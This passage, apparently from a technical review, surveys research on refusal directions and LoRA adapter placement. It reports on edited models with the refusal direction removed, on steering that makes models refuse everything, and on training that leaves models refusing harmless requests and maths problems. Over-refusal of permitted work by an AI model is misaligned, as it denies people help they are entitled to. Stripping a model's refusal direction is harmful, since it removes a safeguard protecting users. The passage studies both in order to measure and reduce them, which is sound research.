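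An earlier pilot had a different fault, because it used different software to compress the original and edited models. The edited model seemed to have lost its uncertainty, but with uncompressed models, the only difference that remained was a drop in words of uncertainty. Repeated predictions also disagreed in 45% of cases over five attempts in the pilot, compared with 5% to 9% in the clean study. A developer who compares a downloaded edited model with the original could easily measure faults like these instead of the effect of the edit.

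Fafuła pre-registered three predictions, and only the one about optimism held up as planned. The second was that the edited models would less often state a confidence of 0.45 or below, but hardly any decision in any of the four models had a stated confidence that low. Fafuła chose another threshold, 0.60, after seeing the data, and at that threshold Gemma moved in the opposite direction to the prediction. The third was that the edited models would use fewer words of doubt. Fafuła was supposed to fix the list of words before the run but wrote it afterwards, and the result depends on which words are on it. The combined count of uncertainty words and concessions rises in Gemma and falls in Qwen.

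Two other departures from the plan are less worrying. Fafuła planned to combine the five decisions for each share and week into one verdict, but instead analysed every decision and treated whole weeks as the independent units, which gives more cautious intervals. Fafuła also decided to extend the study from 20 large companies to 40 medium-sized ones based on early results that included the faulty run, but the clean data also met the condition for extending it. Fafuła disclosed all these departures.

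The study's main limitation is that it covers only one task, one role, one language (Polish) and two edited models from a single supplier, whose exact method is not fully public. The models may have become more positive in general, not just about shares. The study also lacks a control that removes an unrelated direction, so it doesn't show that removing the refusal direction specifically caused the change. It is good evidence that these two edited models make different decisions from their originals, but weak evidence of how common such shifts are.

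### Adding refusals raises both kinds

Some developers want a model to refuse harmful requests more often. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that steering is a poor tool for this. They built 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, such as refusals of dangerous requests, unclear questions, and questions that treat the model as a person. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6.

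They then steered three models on 200 prompts, chosen so that half deserved a refusal and each unsteered model was right exactly half the time. Steered with the main safety direction, Gemma 2 9B refused every prompt, harmful or not. Across all 11 directions and all three models, accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%. Needless refusals also rose along with warranted ones when the researchers tried weaker settings. This matters because a model steered at the original strengths refuses almost everything, so those accuracy figures alone would not rule out a better balance with gentler steering.

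The directions changed the reasons the models gave for refusing. One made a model stress that it was not human, another made it say briefly that it did not understand, and others made it mention the law or safety. "I can't do that because I am an AI" is a self-report as well as a refusal. A developer can apparently change such self-reports while keeping the refusal rate about the same, although applying the directions this strongly leaves the model hardly useful for anything else.

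The evidence on removing a direction is harder to interpret. Joad and colleagues write that removing the safety direction largely ended safety refusals but left 30% to 50% of other refusals in place, such as refusals of unclear questions. Yet one of their tables shows that removing it turned only 2% to 14% of refusals into answers, depending on the model. These results are hard to reconcile, but both suggest that a single direction does not control every kind of refusal.

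### Training with matched harmless requests

Training can separate the two kinds of refusal better if the data include the right harmless examples. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces needless refusals to the harmless parts of harmful requests used in training. For instance, a request for help with a fake testimonial video contains the innocent phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". A model that sees such phrases only alongside refusals can learn to refuse whenever they appear.

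To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of each training request. A version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything turned down 4% of these cleaned requests before training and all of them after training on refusals alone. When the training also included ordinary harmless examples, the model refused 71% of the cleaned requests. It refused 45% of loose paraphrases that shared less with the original requests, a drop that the explanation predicts.

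They then replaced about 22,000 ordinary harmless examples with 248 based on the cleaned requests. The table gives the results for Llama 3 in percent.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary examples | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0 | 95.75 | 0.99 |
| Refuses database questions (SQL-1K) | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| Refuses general requests (Koala) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
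| Refuses harmless requests that sound harmful (OR-Bench) | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Answers harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| Answers harmful requests (HEx-PHI) | 84.6 | 0 | 2.1 |

With ordinary examples, the model refused nearly every mathematics problem. A benchmark would have recorded an almost total loss of mathematical ability, although the model had mainly started refusing to answer. The matched examples removed most of this damage, but the model also answered a few more harmful requests. Results were similar for Qwen2.5 7B, which went from refusing 30.4% of mathematics problems to refusing none.

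Xue and colleagues write that their method brings needless refusals below the original level, but their table contradicts this. Refusals stayed above that level on every harmless test except Qwen's mathematics test, where both figures are zero. The trained Llama still refused more than half of the harmless requests that sound harmful, which are the ones most like the purchaseVoucher case. A low refusal rate also doesn't show how many mathematics answers were right.

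The result fits the earlier account of why models learn broad lessons. Ordinary examples look so different from the harmful ones that a model can fit both by refusing anything phrased like a harmful request. It cannot fit the matched examples that way. The account explains refusals of similar requests better than refusals of mathematics problems, which have little in common with the harmful examples.

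The wording of the refusals may also matter. Joad and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Minji Kim and Hyounghun Kim, which found that training on reasons for refusing, instead of stock phrases, reduced needless refusals and preserved safety. Researchers have also tried using LoRA for safety training to limit the damage to reasoning.

### Steering only some requests

Steering can be more selective if it acts only on requests that appear harmful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several such methods. One checks the model's activations and adds the refusal vector only when they look like those of a harmful request, and another adjusts the strength of the vector to each request. A third, AlphaSteer, tries to make the change vanish on harmless requests. In outline, it replaces the fixed vector with a matrix D, so that an activation h becomes

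h + Dh

and chooses D so that Db is close to zero for the activations b of a sample of harmless requests. This protects harmless requests that resemble the sample. It may fail on a harmless request that the model represents much like a harmful one.

These methods are only as selective as their way of telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Because most requests are harmless, even a low error rate on them can cause many needless refusals. Suppose one request in a hundred is harmful, and a detector catches 95% of harmful requests but also reacts to 2% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it would trigger on 95 harmful and 198 harmless ones, so about two thirds of the refusals it caused would be needless.

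Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) note in *OPIUM* that vectors meant to make a model more useful can weaken its safety, just as refusal vectors can cause needless refusals. Their method adjusts an existing vector to preserve its effect on one set of prompts. On a second set, where the original vector causes harm, the adjusted vector makes the model's internal activations match those of a better-behaved reference. They report a better balance between safety and usefulness than with ordinary steering.

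A developer can judge that balance only by measuring capability and both kinds of refusal on the same model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) does this with answers to harmful requests, refusals of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and accuracy on MMLU. It also cites evidence that safety-trained models refuse too much in some of the most important security work, such as protecting computer systems and analysing malware. A general set of harmless prompts may contain few such requests, so a developer whose customers do that work should test those requests separately. The results on TruthfulQA and share predictions are reasons to also test truthfulness and disposition, since MMLU would have missed most of both effects.

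## Which parts of the network a LoRA adapter changes

Researchers who train models to state their confidence have put LoRA adapters in different places. Jang and colleagues adapted only the query and value matrices in attention, as did ConfTuner. Cacioli adapted all seven matrices in every layer, as did Wang and colleagues. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), which trains small models to detect concepts that researchers inject into their activations, also used all seven. Different placements can evidently change what a model says about itself, but these studies don't show which has the fewest side effects.

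### What each matrix does

For the token at position t, an attention block computes

output(t) = W_O Σₛ a(t, s) W_V xₛ

The sum runs over every position s up to and including t, and xₛ is the model's internal representation of the token at s. The weight a(t, s) is large when the query W_Q xₜ matches the key W_K xₛ. An adapter on the query or key matrix changes which tokens the model draws on, while an adapter on the value or output matrix changes what it copies from them.

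An MLP block computes

output = W_down [φ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)]

Here φ is a simple non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The gate matrix controls which of the block's thousands of internal units are active, the up matrix sets the values they carry, and the down matrix converts those values into a vector that the block adds to the residual stream.

MLP matrices are larger than attention matrices, so a LoRA adapter of the same rank has more trainable parameters on them. In Llama 3.1 8B, each unit of rank adds 26,624 parameters per layer across the four attention matrices and 55,296 across the three MLP matrices. A comparison at equal rank therefore trains about twice as many parameters in the MLP as in attention.

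An adapter placement that changes the target behavior more is not necessarily more selective. A fair comparison of side effects requires placements with equal effects on the target, but most published comparisons of placements report only the effect on the target.

### Refusal training that spares reasoning

Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained three reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on harmful requests, each followed by the thought "I should not answer this question!" and a refusal. They scored safety on 310 harmful requests and accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science (GPQA) and two programming tests.

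They saved a copy of each model after every pass through the data, with 5 passes for full fine-tuning and 10 for LoRA. They plotted safety against accuracy and kept the copies that no other copy from the same method beat on both. The kept copies form a curve for each method, so a reader can compare the methods' accuracy at the same level of safety, which is close to matching them on the target effect.

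Full fine-tuning made the models safe but lowered their accuracy. LoRA made them about as safe and kept accuracy close to the original, though the 14B model did slightly worse on programming and the 8B model slightly worse on AIME. Most of the LoRA runs used rank-1 adapters on only the MLP matrices.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared placements on the 14B model at rank 1. Adapters on the MLP matrices gave a similar trade-off to adapters on all seven matrices. An adapter on the up matrix alone, with a third of the trainable parameters of the full MLP adapters, often matched them and did better on both programming tests. An adapter on the down matrix alone was noticeably worse, and in their summary they report the same for the gate matrix.

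They did not test attention adapters alone and left that to future work, so their results show that attention adapters add little once the MLP has adapters, but not that they would do worse by themselves. The placement results also come from a single model, and the curves are built from each run's best copies, so small gaps between the curves could be due to chance.

After full fine-tuning, the model probably lost some accuracy because it refused problems, not because it reasoned worse. The original programming test started each reply with a line announcing a Python solution. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed that line, partly because it forced the fully fine-tuned model to write code when it would otherwise often have refused. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, as it did for the Llama 3 model that refused nearly every school mathematics problem. LoRA may have kept the refusals from spreading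 rather than protecting the ability to reason. A developer would welcome either, but would also want to test the model on harmless requests that *sound* harmful, which this study did not include.

### Placement comparisons that disagree

Adapters in attention seem to be poor at storing new facts. In *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained each adapter on generated questions and answers about one long story or patient record, then tested the model with questions about the same text. Attention-only adapters did worst, but all the adapters had the same rank, so the attention-only ones had fewer parameters to train.

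The gap between MLP and attention adapters remains when they have similar numbers of trainable parameters. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured how much information an adapter can store. An MLP adapter with about 415,000 trainable parameters stored 2.27 bits per parameter, while an attention adapter with 406,000 stored 0.53. When the learning rate was tripled, the MLP figure barely changed but the attention adapter stored nothing, so poor tuning can explain part of an apparent weakness of attention adapters.

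*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, deals with both problems by matching the number of trainable parameters and searching for the best learning rate for each placement. Attention-only adapters still learned less than MLP-only ones, and adding attention adapters to MLP ones brought no benefit. The pattern held in a second model, on a small reasoning dataset and in reinforcement learning on mathematics. This is the most careful comparison of strength, but it measured only training loss or reward, not side effects.

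Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Where Should LoRA Go?*, reached the opposite conclusion with two small hybrid models, which combine attention with a recurrent component that carries a running summary of the text forward. After training on 2,000 school mathematics problems, both models scored highest with adapters in attention alone. The lead over adapters in the MLP was small (no more than four questions in one model and about 12 of 256 in the other), and each result comes from one training run. The safer reading is that attention did about as well with far fewer trainable numbers.

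One of the hybrids also shows that the effects of separate adapters do not add up. Attention adapters alone raised its mathematics score from 29.7% to 39.8% and MLP adapters alone raised it to 38.3%, but training both together lowered it to 14.8%. Its scores on the other benchmarks stayed normal.

Borobia and colleagues measured side effects and write that attention-only placement protects other abilities best in both models, but their figures are less consistent. After training on general conversations, the same hybrid lost 3.9 points on mathematics with attention adapters and 15.2 with MLP adapters. After training on code, it lost 11.3 points with attention adapters and 9.4 with MLP adapters. None of the trained models could write working programs, and no benchmark measured conversation, so the attention adapters may have caused less damage after conversation training because they had learned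 less.

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained rank-1 adapters on all seven matrices of a 32-billion-parameter model, then removed some of them. Without the attention adapters, the model kept most of its gain on one mathematics test and some of it on the other two tests. Without the MLP adapters, it scored below the original model on AIME. This suggests that the MLP adapters contributed more to the gain, but the two groups were trained together, and either one might have learned to compensate for the other's absence if it had been trained alone.

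*Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models on multiple-choice tasks and also tested whether they kept their ability in mathematics. With adapters on only the query, key and value matrices, the larger model scored 44.87% on easy science questions, compared with 93.69% with adapters on the full set of matrices. MLP-only adapters came within a point of the full set on average. Accuracy on mathematics stayed stable whichever matrices the researchers adapted. This is evidence that placement does not have a large effect on side effects, but the method is designed to protect reasoning, so it may have hidden differences that ordinary LoRA would show.

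### Effects outside the adapted matrices

An adapter in attention also changes what the MLP blocks do, because they read from the residual stream that attention writes to. In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) put adapters on the query, key and value matrices of a 0.5-billion-parameter model and left the MLP weights frozen. They interfered with each block's output in turn and measured how much the probability of the model's most likely next token changed. MLP blocks accounted for 58.4% of the total change and attention blocks for 41.6%.

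Much of that 58.4% has little to do with LoRA, since interfering with a block also disrupts its normal function. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced one block's output in the adapted model with its output from a run without the adapters. MLP blocks then accounted for 62% to 64% of the effect, but their share was already 56% to 60% in reference measurements on the model without LoRA. Only about four to six percentage points seem specific to the adapters. The result still shows that frozen MLP blocks carry a large part of an attention adapter's effect, so a developer cannot preserve an MLP's function just by freezing its weights.

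The table brings these comparisons together.

| Study | Task | Model | Trainable numbers | Outcome | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | Refusing harmful requests | 14B reasoning model | Rank 1, unequal counts | MLP matches all seven; up matrix does well, down matrix worse; attention alone untested | Reasoning, at comparable safety |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Following instructions | Llama 3.1 8B | Attention 0.25 billion, MLP 0.24 billion | MLP better | Not measured |
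| Zuo, Wang and colleagues | Storing documents | Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B | Equal rank, fewer in attention | Attention behind the MLP by 0.02 to 0.09 on a 0-to-1 scale of word overlap | Not measured |
| Borobia and colleagues | School mathematics | 0.8B hybrid | Attention 1.08 million, MLP 5.31 million | Attention 39.8%, MLP 38.3% | Measured, but not at equal target effect |
| Borobia and colleagues | School mathematics | 0.5B hybrid | Attention 2.21 million, MLP 5.31 million | Attention 55.5%, MLP 50.8% | Measured, but not at equal target effect |
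| Ward and colleagues | Reasoning | Qwen2.5 32B | Rank 1 on all seven, under 0.03% of the model | AIME falls from 50.0% to 36.7% without attention adapters, 13.3% without MLP adapters | Not measured |
| *Null-Basis LoRA* | Multiple-choice questions | Qwen2.5 1.5B and 3B | Unequal counts | Query, key and value alone far worse on several tasks | Mathematics stable across placements |
| Zuo, Huang and Wang | Instructions, code and dialogue | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Rank 8, attention only | MLP blocks account for 58.4% of the measured effect | Not measured |

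These studies disagree less than they appear to, because they tested different things. Storing a patient record requires new information, which MLP blocks seem well suited to hold. A model that can already do some school mathematics may only need to use its existing skills differently, which a small change in attention could achieve. The hybrids also have an unusual structure, and one of them has full attention in only 6 of its 24 layers. Zuo, Huang and Wang measured which blocks transmit a change, which is a different question from where to train it.

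### Layers

The evidence that adapter placement affects selectivity is better for layers than for types of matrix. In *Where to Adapt Matters*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output to measure how much the layer changes the input's direction. They put adapters only in the layers with low similarity, where the model's output also tends to be more sensitive to changes in the weights.

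When Llama 3.2 3B was trained on mathematics, its average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose from 55.0% to 65.8% with adapters in every layer and to 66.9% with adapters in only the selected layers. On three tests of everyday and scientific reasoning, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 43.8% with every layer adapted, but only to 58.1% with the selected ones. Because the two versions scored nearly the same in mathematics, the 14-point gap in reasoning is a fair measure of how much better the selected layers confine the change to mathematics. Llama 3.2 1B showed the same pattern with a smaller gap, scoring 25.8% in reasoning with every layer adapted and 31.8% with the selected ones.

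Some of the lost accuracy may come from a change in how the models answer. After ordinary LoRA training, Llama 3 8B scored 18.5% on a social reasoning test with three options per question, below the 33% expected from guessing. A model that had only forgotten the material should do no worse than guessing, so many of Llama's replies were probably in a form that the scoring program rejected.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman got the best balance of safety and reasoning by adapting the middle layers. They adapted the up matrix in 16 of the 14B model's 48 layers, either layers 5–20, 17–32 or 25–40. Adapting layers 17–32 worked as well as adapting all 48 on AIME and GPQA and slightly worse on programming, while the other two groups were clearly worse. The best layers for refusals may not be the best for another target. Zuo, Huang and Wang ranked layers by importance for four datasets and found that the top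 seven layers for any two datasets overlapped by only 39.5% on average.

The closest thing to a test on self-reports also concerns layers. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, invented 100 characters with random preferences, such as how much Gregor Samsa cares about the noise and price of a washing machine. They trained Qwen models to make these characters' choices without describing the preferences. They then asked the models, in a new conversation, to give the preferences as numbers, and compared the answers with the preferences that the models' choices implied.

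With adapters in all 40 layers, Qwen3-14B followed the intended preferences but described its choices inaccurately. With adapters in only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its descriptions were much more accurate, and its choices still had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the intended preferences. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can describe a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for later layers to put it into words. They rule out the smaller number of trainable parameters as the explanation for the improvement.

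This is good evidence that the choice of layers can affect self-reports more than behaviour. But the self-reports are about characters the model plays, and the training targeted the choices. The researchers adapted every type of matrix, so the experiment does not compare attention with the MLP. It also does not show whether adapting only early layers causes more or less damage to unrelated tasks.

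### Rank, learning rate and training length

Differences in other settings can easily confound a comparison of adapter placements. Kutsyk and Zieliński retrained a behaviour with different LoRA settings, and the introspection adapter mostly stopped reporting it. They had changed the rank from 16 to 64, the constant α from 32 to 256, and the adapted layers from all of them to all but the last ten, so we can't tell from that failure alone which change mattered.

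Low rank is one explanation for LoRA's smaller side effects. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that rank 1 gave the best trade-off on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA. They also analysed a simple linear model that already performs an old task and then learns a new one. If r is the adapter's rank and r_new the rank that the new task needs, the added error on the old task is at most about

C · (r − r_new)/D

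C is the error of a model that always outputs zero. D measures how many directions the old task uses, and equals the sum of the squared singular values of the task's matrix divided by the largest squared singular value. An adapter whose rank is three higher than it needs could increase the error on the old task by up to 19% of C when D is 15.5, but by only 2.5% when D is 118.5. Complex skills such as reasoning plausibly have a large D, which would explain why they survive.

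The analysis assumes that the two tasks depend on perpendicular directions in the input. Developers usually don't know whether this is true, and overlap between the directions is a major reason to expect side effects. The researchers also tried LoRA refusal training on a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model, where they wanted to preserve the ability to follow instructions, and the good trade-off disappeared. Their theory predicts this, but the model was also much smaller than the others, which could have contributed. A developer adapting a small chat assistant can't assume that the results from reasoning models will carry over.

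Low rank can also weaken the effect a developer wants without preventing unwanted changes in behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models to explain their own behaviour and tested whether their explanations matched their new behaviour better than their original behaviour. Behaviour drifted at every rank from 32 to 256, though less than with full fine-tuning. The explanations matched the new behaviour better only at the higher ranks.

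Learning rate complicates comparisons with full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the same rate, 0.00005, for both, so LoRA probably trained more gently. They partly addressed this by giving LoRA twice as many passes and comparing whole curves, but some of its advantage could still come from gentler training. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2025) raises a similar problem because, in programming and mathematics, LoRA preserved other abilities better than full fine-tuning but learned substantially less in standard low-rank settings.

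Training length can matter more than any of these settings. In Atkinson and colleagues' experiment on Qwen3-32B, the correlation between the model's choices and the intended preferences rose from 0.82 after 1,000 steps to 0.92 after 3,000, while the correlation between its self-reports and its choices rose from 0.25 to 0.83. Two adapter placements compared at the same step could therefore give very different self-reports only because the model learns faster with one of them.

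### A direct test on self-reports and confidence

No published study seems to have compared attention-only with MLP-only adapters on self-reports or stated confidence while also measuring side effects. Bozoukov and colleagues changed self-reports with a rank-1 adapter on a single MLP matrix. Their result shows that this can be enough, but not that an attention-only adapter would do worse.

The comparison would be affordable for a university group. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sizes of the matrices allow almost exact matching of parameter counts:

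| Adapted matrices | Rank | Trainable numbers per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Query and value | 54 | 718,848 |
| All four in attention | 27 | 718,848 |
| All three in the MLP | 13 | 718,848 |
| Up matrix only | 39 | 718,848 |
| All seven | 9 | 737,280 |

Matching the parameter counts makes the ranks differ, so the experiment also needs a version with attention adapters at rank 13. If it performs like the rank 27 version, the difference in rank does not explain the result.

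The researchers would train the model's stated confidence with a loss computed only on the confidence statement. To measure the target effect, they would have every trained model state its confidence in the same answers, written by the original model, and compute the Brier score. Because the answers are fixed, a model can't improve its score by answering differently. The researchers would need to search for a learning rate separately for each adapter placement and save copies of the model often during training, so that they can compare side effects between models with matching Brier scores.

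The tests for side effects should be the same for every placement and fixed before training. They should cover written answers in mathematics and programming, the length of those answers, truthfulness, and refusals of harmful and harmless requests. They should also cover decisions such as the share predictions, some long tasks, and questions on which the model may abstain or revise its answer. If scores vary between runs by 1.7 points, as in the pilot runs by Alderete and colleagues, 12 seeds per placement would be enough to detect a difference of 2 points. Each placement also needs a control with shuffled confidence labels.

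The same experiment should be run on identity answers, because the best placement may differ. The name of a model's maker is a fact to store, which is a reason to adapt the MLP. Stated confidence seems to depend on information that gathers just after the answer and reaches the final token through attention, so adapting attention might work better there. This is a guess from separate lines of evidence. The results on layers also make it worth testing the best placement in only the early, middle or late layers. If the placements still cause similar side effects at the same target effect, with intervals inside the agreed margin, developers can choose among them on cost.
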